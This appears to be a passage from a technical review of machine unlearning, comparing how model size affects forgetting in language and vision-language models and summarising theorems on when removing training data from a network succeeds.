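The image classifiers in the earlier experiments had fewer than 100 million parameters, while language models can have many billions. The goal of unlearning is also different for language models. A photograph in CIFAR-10 is one training example, but a fact such as the capital of France appears in thousands of documents in many wordings. Deleting one of those documents has almost no effect, so researchers usually try to remove the fact itself.

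The retrained model is often missing as well. To retrain a language model without a fact from its pretraining data, developers would have to find every document that states the fact and repeat all of pretraining. TOFU avoids this by fine-tuning a finished model on invented authors, who do not appear in the pretraining data. The retrained model is then the same finished model fine-tuned on only the retain set, which makes it practical to train. Even so, studies that compare model sizes mostly skip this retraining and measure how much each model still recalls.

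### Qwen2.5 models and invented authors

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) tracked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters while fine-tuning them on TOFU and then unlearning 10% of it. They scored recall from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduced, using both the original questions (verbatim recall) and reworded ones (paraphrased recall).

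Before unlearning, both kinds of recall grew with the number of parameters $N$, roughly as $CN^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.269$ for verbatim recall and $\alpha = 0.111$ for paraphrased recall. Over the 14-fold range of model sizes, these curves rise by factors of about 2.0 and 1.3.

The team then applied two unlearning methods. SimNPO lowers the average per-token probability of the answers to be forgotten, and its updates get weaker as that probability falls. MASC, the team's own method, lowers the probability of an answer's next token only where that token still dominates the model's most likely alternatives. The table gives the values of the fitted curves after unlearning.

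| Score after unlearning | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall, MASC | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Verbatim recall, SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Paraphrased recall, MASC | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrased recall, SimNPO | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Utility, MASC | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Utility, SimNPO | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Utility rose steadily with model size, while recall showed no clear trend. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger models mainly improve the utility side of the trade-off. However, they measured utility after unlearning, not how much unlearning reduced it, so larger models may have scored higher partly because they were better to begin with.

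MASC's stopping rule partly accounts for the similar levels of forgetting. On TOFU, a token counts as dominant if it has more than 70% of the combined probability of itself and its ten most likely alternatives. Training stops once fewer than 47.5% of the positions in a small sample of the forget set have a dominant token. For a 20-token answer that meets this condition, the probability of reproducing it exactly is at most $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%. If models of every size train until they meet the same condition, they should end with similar recall. SimNPO has no such rule, but its push to forget weakens as forgetting progresses, which may have a similar effect.

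The recall scores also partly reflect guessing. Before any training on TOFU, the four models had verbatim scores of 0.20, 0.19, 0.38 and 0.43, from smallest to largest. They could not have known the invented authors, so they must have produced plausible wording that overlapped with the answers. The exponent of 0.269 therefore reflects both better guessing and stronger memorisation.

After unlearning, the largest model scored about 0.41, close to its score before it had seen TOFU. The smallest scored about 0.39, nearly twice its initial score, so it may have forgotten less. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of TOFU's answers, which unlearning should not remove. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned only on the retain set scored 0.40 on the forget set. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model of each size in the same way would show which size came closest to the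 score it should have after unlearning.

None of the methods matched retraining in a stricter test on the Llama-2 model. The test compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer true answers to altered ones, and gives a small p-value when the models are easy to tell apart. The best method, MASC, had an average p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The similar scores across sizes therefore mean that the models reproduced the answers about equally often, a weaker result than matching a model that was never trained on them.

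### Larger models that retain more

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion about size with other Qwen-2.5 models. They tried to remove what the models had learned in pretraining about real people, such as the novelist Stephen King. Their method, PURGE, starts with a list of 50 names and terms that identify the person. The model writes several answers to each question, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and penalises departures from the original model.

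The researchers tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Recall after unlearning rose with size on fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and questions designed to draw out hidden knowledge. Models of every size retained their general abilities. They conclude that unwanted information is harder to remove from larger models.

That conclusion depends on each model's recall before unlearning. Recall about these people was probably higher in larger models to begin with, and PURGE lowers it only modestly. On Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), PURGE lowered recall from 0.48 to 0.43 on fill-in-the-blank questions, from 0.52 to 0.42 on ordinary questions and from 0.60 to 0.48 on adversarial questions, reductions of 11% to 20%. If it lowered recall by a similar share in each Qwen model, the remaining recall would mostly reflect the starting recall, and the trend would be weak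 evidence of how hard the knowledge was to remove.

Krishnan and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies give better evidence that size can make removal harder, because they divided each score after unlearning by the score before it. They trained models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch and averaged the results over four kinds of fact and three seeds. With gradient ascent, the larger models became worse at answering questions about the forgotten people but kept more of their ability to complete those people's biographies. The trend was similar with SimNPO.

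The unlearning data may explain this result. It contained only questions the models had never trained on, with their answers, and left out the biographies they had memorised. A larger model may be better able to change how it answers questions without changing how it completes a text, much as Alon and Dar's wide classifiers made local edits. If so, the flexibility that limits damage to other knowledge would also make it easier to hide a fact without removing it. The experiment does not test this explanation, and a useful variant would unlearn the biographies directly at each model size.

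### Popular facts in Llama 3

Krishnan and colleagues controlled how often their models saw each biography, but researchers usually have to estimate this for real facts. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) estimated it from the monthly Wikipedia page views of each fact's subject. Their benchmark has about 11,600 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the facts, then tried to remove either the most or the least popular 10%.

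The models had learned popular facts better than unpopular ones in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the largest model scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.05 on the least popular 15%. The smallest model scored 0.10 and 0.01 on the same two groups.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that in larger models, popular facts are harder to unlearn and unlearning them often damages related knowledge. The size comparison is hard to interpret because only the largest model had learned the material. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.99 on the retain set, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 and the 1-billion-parameter model 0.13. The smaller models are unlikely to have lacked the total capacity, since even at Song and Ye's low storage rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 68,000 bits for each fact. Pretraining may have used up most of that capacity, or the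 fine-tuning settings may have suited the largest model best.

Dividing each score by its value before unlearning gives a fairer comparison. NPO in the table is an earlier method related to SimNPO that lowers an answer's probability relative to the original model. Each cell gives the share of recall lost on the forget set, then the share lost on the retain set.

| Method and facts removed | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
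|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, popular facts | 78%, 40% | 89%, 74% | 81%, 59% |
| NPO, popular facts | 72%, 30% | 34%, 63% | 59%, 16% |
| Gradient ascent, rare facts | 88%, 57% | 76%, 61% | 35%, 12% |
| NPO, rare facts | 54%, 29% | 78%, 33% | 21%, 5% |

In these figures, damage does not consistently increase with model size. When gradient ascent removed popular facts, the 3-billion-parameter model lost the largest share of its retained knowledge. With NPO, the largest model forgot a larger share of the popular facts than the 3-billion-parameter model did and lost far less of the rest. On rare facts, it forgot less of the targeted knowledge and also lost less of the rest. Larger models also lost less general knowledge after gradient ascent on popular facts, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, falling by 4.9, 2.2 and 1.1 points from the smallest model to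 the largest. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the losses were 3.3, 4.3 and 3.9 points, with no clear trend.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, but removing popular facts also did more damage. To tell which kind is harder to remove, we need to compare runs that forgot about the same amount. Two NPO runs with 15% forget sets come close. One reduced recall of popular facts to 0.06 and left recall on the retain set at 0.22, while the other reduced recall of rare facts to 0.05 and left retain-set recall at 0.19. Popularity made almost no difference at this level of forgetting, although both runs badly damaged the model.

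With other methods, popular facts were harder to unlearn than rare ones. Gradient difference, which has the same objective as NegGrad+, left recall of the popular 10% at 0.998 in the 8-billion model but lowered recall of the rare 10% to 0.85. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, gradient ascent reduced recall of popular facts by only about 6% and recall of rare facts by 46%. However, Gemma had learned the rare facts only about half as well as the popular ones, so the two groups differed in more than popularity.

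Small changes in training could outweigh all of these effects. When the team used gradient ascent to remove the rarest 15% from the 8-billion-parameter model, one learning rate left 94% of the answers' wording intact. Doubling the learning rate reduced this to 2%, but recall on the retain set also fell from 0.99 to 0.04. The study used one random seed. It also did not tune each model size separately, whereas Alon and Dar did, so a setting that suits one size may be too weak or too strong for another.

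### Harry Potter and US senators

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) tested four models on questions about the Harry Potter novels and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. One unlearning method trained the model to continue relevant text with generic phrases. The other combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. The table shows the percentage of direct questions that each model still answered correctly.

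| Subject and method | OPT, 2.7 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, generic phrases | 7% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 4% | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| Senators, generic phrases | 6% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| Senators, gradient ascent | 5% | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The larger Llama 2 model recalled more than the smaller one in every row. But Llama 3.1, a newer model, recalled at least as much as the larger Llama 2 model with about 60% of its parameters, so parameter count is a poor proxy for these models' knowledge. The unlearning method also made a large difference. Averaged over several phrasings of each question, the 13-billion-parameter model's recall about senators fell from 55.5% to 50.6% with generic phrases and to 29.4% with gradient ascent.

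The researchers also measured how much recall returned when they rephrased the questions. They report the increase relative to recall on the direct question. For Harry Potter, this relative recovery was smaller in larger models with both methods. For senators, it was larger in larger models after the generic-phrase method and barely changed with model size after gradient ascent.

Part of this pattern comes from measuring recovery in relative terms. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, rephrasing raised recall by 16 to 17 percentage points in every model, and the relative recovery shrank only because the larger models started from higher recall. The opposite trend for senators depends heavily on the 13-billion-parameter model, whose recall rose from 30% to 49%. Neither trend is strong evidence about the effect of size, because there were only four models and they came from different families.

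The study's main result concerns how connected a fact is to others. For each subject, Shah and colleagues built a graph linking people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. Each name in a question adds $0.85^h$ to the question's score, where $h$ is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score instead uses a neural network's internal features.

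Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer high-scoring questions correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after the generic-phrase method. After gradient ascent, they were negative in every model and on both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. The generic phrases may hide the answers and leave the connections in place.

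To test whether the connections cause this pattern, the researchers rewrote questions to name more or fewer related people and events while asking for the same fact. Recall changed as the correlations predicted. For low-scoring questions, adding names raised recall from 11% to 69% after the generic-phrase method and lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. But extra names can also hint at the answer, so the rewriting changed more than the score. Hints alone do not easily explain why the same kind of rewriting raised recall after one method and lowered it after the other.

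A fact that is among the hardest to remove with one unlearning method can be among the easiest with another, so there may be no single ranking of facts by difficulty, even within one model.

### Vision-language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* compares two versions of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, using invented people. It also reports that on two earlier benchmarks, models had not properly learned the invented people's details before researchers tried to remove them, so low recall afterwards was not evidence of unlearning. This problem affects the smaller Llama 3 models.

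The new benchmark has 20 invented people, with 100 pictures and 100 questions for each. About 70% of the questions give the person's name, and the rest require the model to recognise the person first. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the exact personal detail in 91.5% of cases, and the 13-billion-parameter model did so in 96.4%.

The researchers then removed 20% of the people, using the same learning rate and number of passes for both models. The table gives the percentage of details that each model still got right when the question included the name. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer.

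| Method | Forget set, 7 billion | Forget set, 13 billion | Retain set, 7 billion | Retain set, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27% | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Gradient difference | 29% | 41% | 75% | 78% |
| Gradient ascent with output penalty | 27% | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| DPO | 42% | 45% | 71% | 65% |
| NPO | 22% | 36% | 50% | 63% |

The larger model remembered more of the forget set with every method, and more of the retain set with every method except DPO. The researchers suggest that larger models store information more redundantly. A simpler explanation is that the same settings changed the larger model less, which would help preserve its knowledge of both sets.

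The results for gradient difference are the best evidence against that simpler explanation. With this method, the larger model kept 12 points more of the forget set but only about 4 points more of the retain set. Its initial recall was only 5 points higher, which is too little to explain the gap. The 7-billion-parameter model with gradient difference also did better on both sets than the 13-billion-parameter model did with gradient ascent, DPO or NPO. These results suggest that the larger model had a worse trade-off between forgetting and retention in this experiment, though tuning each size separately could change the result.

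Unlearning did less damage to the larger model's performance on unrelated tasks. NPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMBench, a general test of vision-language ability, from 71.3 to 68.7, but lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score only from 74.0 to 73.7. Larger models can thus lose less general ability even when they forget less of the target.

### What could explain the disagreement

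Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in when training stops. In the vision-language experiment, both sizes received the same amount of training, and the larger model forgot less. MASC instead trains until a model meets a condition on its outputs, and all the Qwen2.5 models ended with similar recall. Both findings could be true if a larger model needs more steps or a higher learning rate to forget as much, but keeps more of its other abilities when it gets there. Researchers could check this by training each size to several levels of forgetting and comparing utility at the same level.

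Starting recall also matters more for some methods than for others. If a method removes a fixed share of each model's recall, the model that started with higher recall will still have higher recall afterwards, but if it reduces every model to the same level, the difference disappears. PURGE's modest effect on Phi-3-Mini looks more like the first case, and the Qwen2.5 results look like the second. In the second case, a larger model starts with higher recall and loses more, which is compatible with the memorisation account.

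Model size could matter more for unlearning pretraining facts than fine-tuned ones, because pretraining data repeats facts in more forms. TOFU presents its invented authors in a single set of questions and answers, whereas pretraining data may describe a famous author in biographies, reviews and news reports. A model may store the same fact in several forms, and an unlearning method that trains on one form of a question may not affect the others. Larger models also learned more of these real facts in pretraining, as the Llama 3 scores show. But repetition cannot explain the results for vision-language models, because both sizes trained on the same invented people.

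The type of test can also reverse a conclusion. Krishnan and colleagues asked OLMo-7B for facts directly and also had it judge proposed answers as true or false, which they measured by the probabilities of those two words. Even when the model stopped answering reworded questions about frequent facts correctly, its true-or-false score never fell below 99%. Its utility scores also disagreed, since its written answers to unrelated questions got worse but its scores on probability-based multiple-choice tests did not. Studies that measure utility mainly with multiple-choice tests may therefore miss some of the damage.

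For the vision-language models, the measures disagree in the other direction. After NPO, the 13-billion-parameter model still gave the right detail far more often than the 7-billion-parameter model when asked. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* also ranks the true detail against the other details in the dataset by the probability the model assigns to each. A score of 100 means that the true detail always comes first, and random ranking would average 50. The larger model's apparent disadvantage with NPO disappears on this test, where it scored 50 and the smaller model 52. The ranking test uses a different prompt, which may account for some of the contrast.

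The Qwen2.5 study measured recall only through questions, so its results do not contradict the finding that larger models keep more of the underlying biographies. The Qwen2.5 models may also have kept information that neither the original nor the reworded questions brought out. Di Gennaro and colleagues found a clear case of this in a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorised the Harry Potter books. SimNPO reduced the model's score for reproducing passages word for word from 99.7 to 0. When they then rounded the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the score rose to 71. After MASC, the score stayed below 1. They did not repeat this test at other sizes, so it is unknown whether larger models retain more of what they seem to have forgotten.

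## Theorems on when removal from a trained network succeeds

Experiments rarely change a network's size, data and training one at a time. A theorem can vary one and hold the others fixed, but usually only for models far simpler than a real classifier or language model. The theorems on unlearning also use different definitions of success, which explains some of their apparent disagreement with the experiments.

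### When the network already fits everything

A network that fits its training data perfectly has no gradient to follow on the retain set, and Block and colleagues prove that a single step of many common methods then achieves nothing. They consider any update of the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - P_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*) + P_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*) + \xi,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model's weights, the matrices $P_r$ and $P_f$ rescale the two gradients, and $\xi$ is random noise that averages to zero. One step of fine-tuning, gradient ascent or NegGrad+ has this form. Both gradients are zero at a perfect fit, so the update only adds noise.

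The theorem assumes an exact fit and a loss, such as squared error, that reaches its minimum when the prediction equals the label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches its minimum because the network can always become more confident, so its gradients are tiny but not zero. The theorem also covers only an update computed at the original weights. Once the weights have changed slightly, later steps have a nonzero gradient to follow.

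Since the original model already has the lowest possible loss on the retained data, Block and colleagues aim for the least complex model that fits those data:

$$\theta_r^* \in \arg\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{retain}}(\theta'),$$

where $R$ measures complexity, for instance by the overall size of the weights. To approximate this model without retraining, they look for a change $\Delta$ in the weights that lowers $R$ and leaves the retained predictions alone. For a small change, the prediction on example $x_i$ shifts by about $\nabla f(\theta^*, x_i)^\top \Delta$, so they solve

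$$\min_\Delta\ R(\theta^* + \Delta) + \hat{R}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla f(\theta^*, x_i)^\top \Delta = 0 \ \text{ for every retained } x_i.$$

The extra term $\hat{R}$ discourages large changes because the approximation would fail for them. The constraint uses the gradients of the predictions, which do not vanish when the loss does.

For example, a linear model with two weights predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and has trained on a retained input $(1, 0)$ with label 3 and a forget input $(1, 1)$ with label 5. Only the weights $(3, 2)$ fit both. After the deletion, any weights $(3, \theta_2)$ fit the retained example, including the original ones. The unlearned model is the one with the smallest weights, $(3, 0)$, and it predicts 3 for the forget input instead of 5. Training from zero weights on the retained example alone also ends at $(3, 0)$, so here the least complex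 model is the retrained model.

The method is exact for linear models that fit their data and, given a suitable $\hat{R}$, for linear networks with several layers. For two-layer networks with a nonlinear activation, the theorem guarantees only that the result fits the retained data with no more active neurons than there are retained examples. There is no theorem for deeper nonlinear networks. The method targets the least complex model, which ordinary training may not find, so the target can differ from the retrained model.

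Block and colleagues tested the removal of false points from a small network that had learned them along with a sine curve. After 100 passes of unlearning, the network's largest distance from the sine curve had a median of 1.07 with their method, 1.81 with NegGrad+, 1.85 with fine-tuning and 27.7 with gradient ascent. Fine-tuning tended to stay near the original solution, as the theorem suggests.

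In another test, the unlearned network had to classify digits by colour instead of shape. With access to 1% of the retain set, the new method reached 100% accuracy in five passes, compared with 90% for NegGrad+ and 60% for fine-tuning. After ten passes, NegGrad+ and SCRUB also reached 100%, so starting with zero gradients does not necessarily stop these methods in practice. A third test removed colour information from networks trained on coloured versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every method had trouble preserving accuracy on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

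### Coherence and the pull of the old solution

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* analyses what happens after a small push away from the original solution. Let $w$ be the network's displacement from that solution. The paper approximates the loss nearby as quadratic, so the gradient for example $i$ is $H_i w$. The Hessian $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss on that example curves in each direction. Each step lowers the loss on a batch of retained examples and raises it on a batch of forget examples:

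$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\left(\alpha \bar{H}_{\text{forget}} - (1-\alpha)\bar{H}_{\text{retain}}\right) w_k.$$

Here $\bar{H}_{\text{forget}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{retain}}$ are the average Hessians of the two batches, $B$ is the size of each batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the forget set. By the paper's definition, unlearning fails if $w$ shrinks to zero, which returns the network to its old solution, and succeeds if the average squared length of $w$ grows without limit.

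The outcome depends on *coherence*, the extent to which different examples curve the loss in the same directions. For a single set of examples, the measure is

$$\sigma = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i \lambda_{\max}(H_i)}, \qquad S_{ij} = \lVert H_i^{1/2} H_j^{1/2} \rVert_F,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures its overall size. Suppose each of $n$ examples curves the loss equally sharply, and along one direction only. If they all share that direction, $\sigma = n$. If their directions are all perpendicular, $\sigma = 1$.

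For unlearning, the paper pairs every retained example with every forget example, takes a weighted mix of the two Hessians in each pair, and computes $\sigma$ from these mixes. If $D$ is their average, the network leaves the old solution whenever

$$\lambda_{\max}(D) \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{n_r/B - 1} + \alpha\, n_r\sqrt{n_f/B - 1}\right)},$$

where $n_r$ and $n_f$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets. Higher coherence raises the threshold and so makes the old solution harder to leave. Smaller batches lower it, because random differences between batches drive the escape.

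With 50 retained and 50 forget examples, batches of 10, a learning rate of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about $0.028\sigma$. If the largest eigenvalue of $D$ is 2, the network leaves when $\sigma$ is below about 71. If all 2,500 pairs curved the loss along a single shared direction, $\sigma$ would be 2,500.

Besides the quadratic approximation, the theorem assumes that the loss on each example has zero gradient at the old solution, so the network must fit its data almost perfectly. A companion theorem gives a lower threshold, below which the network can return to the old solution. It proves only that some set of Hessians behaves this way, so a particular network may not. In simulations with artificial Hessians, the observed boundary lay between the two thresholds and close to both.

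### Does memorisation make the old solution easier to leave?

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* connects coherence with memorisation using synthetic data with two labels. Half of each input is a shared signal multiplied by the example's label, and the other half is random noise. A two-layer convolutional network can learn the signal when it is strong, but when it is weak, the network has to memorise each example's noise to fit the labels. Independent noise vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so memorised examples should have low coherence, and the network should move away from the old solution more easily.

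The mathematics supports this conclusion less firmly than the paper claims. It gives an upper bound for the numerator of $\sigma$ and another for the denominator, then divides one by the other. That ratio need not follow $\sigma$ itself. Between data that is all noise and data that is all signal, the ratio changes by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2\sqrt{c_r c_f}}{c_r + c_f},$$

where $c_r$ and $c_f$ are the relative weights of the retain and forget sets. This factor is never more than 2. The theorem therefore makes the mechanism plausible without strictly proving that memorisation lowers coherence.

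The first experiment used 50 synthetic samples, with 25 to forget and 25 to retain. The researchers varied the signal strength and the number of dimensions, trained a small network in each setting and applied 90 unlearning steps. The loss on the forget set rose most where the network had low training loss but high test error, which is where it had memorised the most. A network retrained without the forget set would also do badly on it in those settings, so some rise in the loss is correct. The experiment does not show which network came closest to its retrained counterpart.

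The second experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, on the assumption that more noise causes more memorisation. The forget set was 10% of the training data. The table shows the average loss on the forget set and how much that loss varied between runs.

| Unlearning steps | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
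| 150 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.17 |
| 250 | 0.18 ± 0.21 | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.61 |
| 350 | 0.65 ± 0.77 | 0.85 ± 0.80 | 2.45 ± 1.51 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

The loss barely moved at first and then rose at an increasing rate, as expected for a network leaving an unstable solution. But only the results for the noisiest images are clearly different, and those for the two lower noise levels overlap almost completely. A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. The final loss was 5.6, so the network had become confidently wrong, perhaps far more so than a retrained one.

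### Leaving the old solution and matching a retrained model

Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearning strongly memorised images left a network further from its retrained version. This is compatible with memorised images being the easiest to remove, because the two studies measure different things.

An ordinary photograph of a cat has high coherence with the retained data because many other cats support its label, so it is hard to make the network misclassify it. In the stability analysis, this is a failure to unlearn. However, a network retrained without it would also predict "cat", so leaving the prediction unchanged is correct. If a cat is mislabelled "chair", little else depends on that label, so a method can easily raise its loss. But to match retraining, the network must also return to predicting "cat" with about the right confidence, which raising the loss on "chair" does not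 ensure.

The network can leave the old solution without forgetting, because the threshold remains finite when $\alpha = 0$, that is, when the network trains only on retained data. The analysis also does not guarantee that the network still performs well on the retained data after it leaves.

Zhao and colleagues compared different images in one network, whereas the stability experiments compared networks trained on different data. Both sets of results fit the earlier suggestion that memorisation can increase how much must be removed while making each removal less disruptive.

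### Why gradient ascent can move the model away from retraining

Raising the loss on the forget set is an especially poor goal when that set is random, because a network retrained without those images is about as accurate on them as on test images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that worsening a network's results on a random forget set inevitably harms its test performance.

Their bound on the difference between those two accuracies does not prove that much. It applies to the retrained network, which never saw the deleted images. An unlearning method has those images, so it could teach the network wrong answers for them and leave most of its other answers unchanged. Something close to this could happen in Alon and Dar's wide networks, which changed mainly near the deleted images. Such a network would keep its test accuracy but fail to match retraining.

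Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set can do direct harm in a simple form of logistic regression. The data splits into groups, each of which affects a different weight. Within a group, every example pushes the weight in the same direction and by the same amount. The proof uses an exponential loss in place of the usual logistic one and adds a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$ for each weight. The final weight for a group then satisfies $w e^w = s/\lambda$, with

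$$s_{\text{original}} = \frac{R_j + F_j}{R + F}, \qquad s_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{R_j}{R}, \qquad s_{\text{descent-ascent}} = \frac{R_j}{R} - \frac{F_j}{F}.$$

Here $R$ and $F$ are the total numbers of retained and forget examples, and $R_j$ and $F_j$ are the numbers in group $j$.

Suppose a request deletes 100 of 1,000 examples, including 5 of the 105 in one group. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the original weight is about 1.78. Retraining raises it to 1.81, because the group now makes up a larger share of the data. Descent-ascent lowers it to 1.44. Every step towards that solution moves the weight further from the retrained value, so stopping early cannot help. If the group keeps 100 examples and the request still deletes 100 overall, retraining raises the weight and descent-ascent lowers it for any number of deletions in the group from 2 to 11.

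In the extreme case, all the examples belong to one group. Deleting some of them should not change the model, since the rest contain the same information. But the ascent and descent terms cancel exactly, so the penalty shrinks the weight to zero.

Fine-tuning after descent-ascent does not always repair the damage. The paper gives an example with a two-parameter network and 14 points, four of which are identical, where two of those four must be deleted. Retraining keeps the old decision boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. With descent-ascent, the two deleted copies cancel the two that remain, as if all four were being deleted. The method then favors a boundary that classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly. That boundary is a local minimum of the loss on the retained points, so fine-tuning can fail to leave it.

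The researchers also tested a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with KLoM, the measure that compares predictions example by example. In most runs, gradient ascent and descent-ascent either barely changed the network or badly damaged it. A few runs seemed to forget ten random images without much damage, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results. No run made progress on the images that most influenced the network's predictions. On another selected set, containing 0.2% of the training data, some descent-ascent runs brought predictions closer to those of retrained networks without breaking the network, using about a quarter of the compute that retraining takes.

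### What a model must store to allow later deletions

Gradient ascent and NPO use only the trained model and the forget set. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that no method that uses only these two inputs can work for every learning algorithm.

A learner that returns the smallest positive example as its decision threshold will return 3 for a dataset with positive examples at 3, 4 and 9, and also for one with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9. If someone deletes the example at 3, retraining gives a threshold of 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, a model with threshold 3 and a request to delete 3, so it cannot give the right answer for both.

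The general theorem allows randomised methods that meet two conditions. Their output must be statistically close to that of retraining for every dataset and every permitted request, where $\varepsilon$ measures the remaining difference. They must also return the model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, which rules out a method that ignores its input and always returns the same model.

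Suppose $N$ datasets produce the same model but have widely separated retrained models after the same deletion. The method's single distribution of outputs must then give some probability to the area around each of the $N$ targets. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which leads to the bound

$$\varepsilon \ge \log N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u).$$

Here $u$ is the chance that either the method or the randomness of retraining puts a model far from its target, and $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, depends on how the definition measures statistical distance. When $u$ is near zero, $\varepsilon$ must be at least about $\log N$. A second bound in the same theorem grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero, so a more precise method has a worse guarantee.

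A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Models trained with and without one example can be arbitrarily far apart, so if the method adds a fixed amount of random noise to its output, no finite $\varepsilon$ works for all datasets. This result covers a version that returns the full weight vector, whose length has no limit.

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model must store for forget-only unlearning to succeed. If the threshold learner trains on 1,000 examples from 16,000 possible positions, its ordinary output on the datasets in the proof contains $\log_2(16{,}000/1{,}000) = 4$ bits of information about the data. To support almost exact unlearning of up to 100 examples, the model must contain about 400 bits, because successive deletions reveal new thresholds that the learner would otherwise have discarded.

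Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, can require extra storage even to delete a single example. In the paper's example, every input belongs to exactly one category and every label is $+1$ or $-1$. If the labels in each category sum to zero, all the fitted weights are zero. Deleting one example labeled $+1$ from a category with $n_j$ examples should change that category's weight to $-1/(n_j - 1 + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. The original weight is zero whatever the value of $n_j$, so computing the new weight requires storing extra information about $n_j$.

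"Memorise" is broader here than in the memorisation score, covering any information about the dataset that the model contains, even if it does not affect current predictions. A network could have many highly memorised labels and still lack the information needed for a deletion. A larger network has more room for such information, but nobody has shown that ordinary training stores it in a usable form. Radić and colleagues leave open whether the memorisation already present in overparameterised networks could be used for deletion.

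The theorem does not apply to fine-tuning, NegGrad+ or SCRUB, because these methods use retained data. It also does not rule out that a method using only the examples to be forgotten could succeed on particular requests, since the guarantee it considers must hold for every request.

### Deletion capacity and the number of parameters

Methods that can use the retained data have much better guarantees, at least for simple models. A method's *deletion capacity* is the largest number of examples it can remove while keeping its expected error on new data within an allowance $a$ of the best possible. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) compares how this capacity depends on the number of training examples $n$ and the number of parameters $d$.

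| Method | Deletion capacity, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Train with differential privacy and ignore deletion requests | $n\sqrt{a\varepsilon/d}$ |
| Take one step using second derivatives, then add noise | $n\min\{a,\ \sqrt{a}\,(\varepsilon/d)^{1/4}\}$ |
| Continue training on the retain set to near its minimum, then add noise | $n\sqrt{a}$ |

If the number of parameters rises from 100 to a million, the first capacity falls by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of up to 10. The third does not change, and no method can improve on its dependence on $n$ and $a$. The running time of the method that achieves it still grows with $d$.

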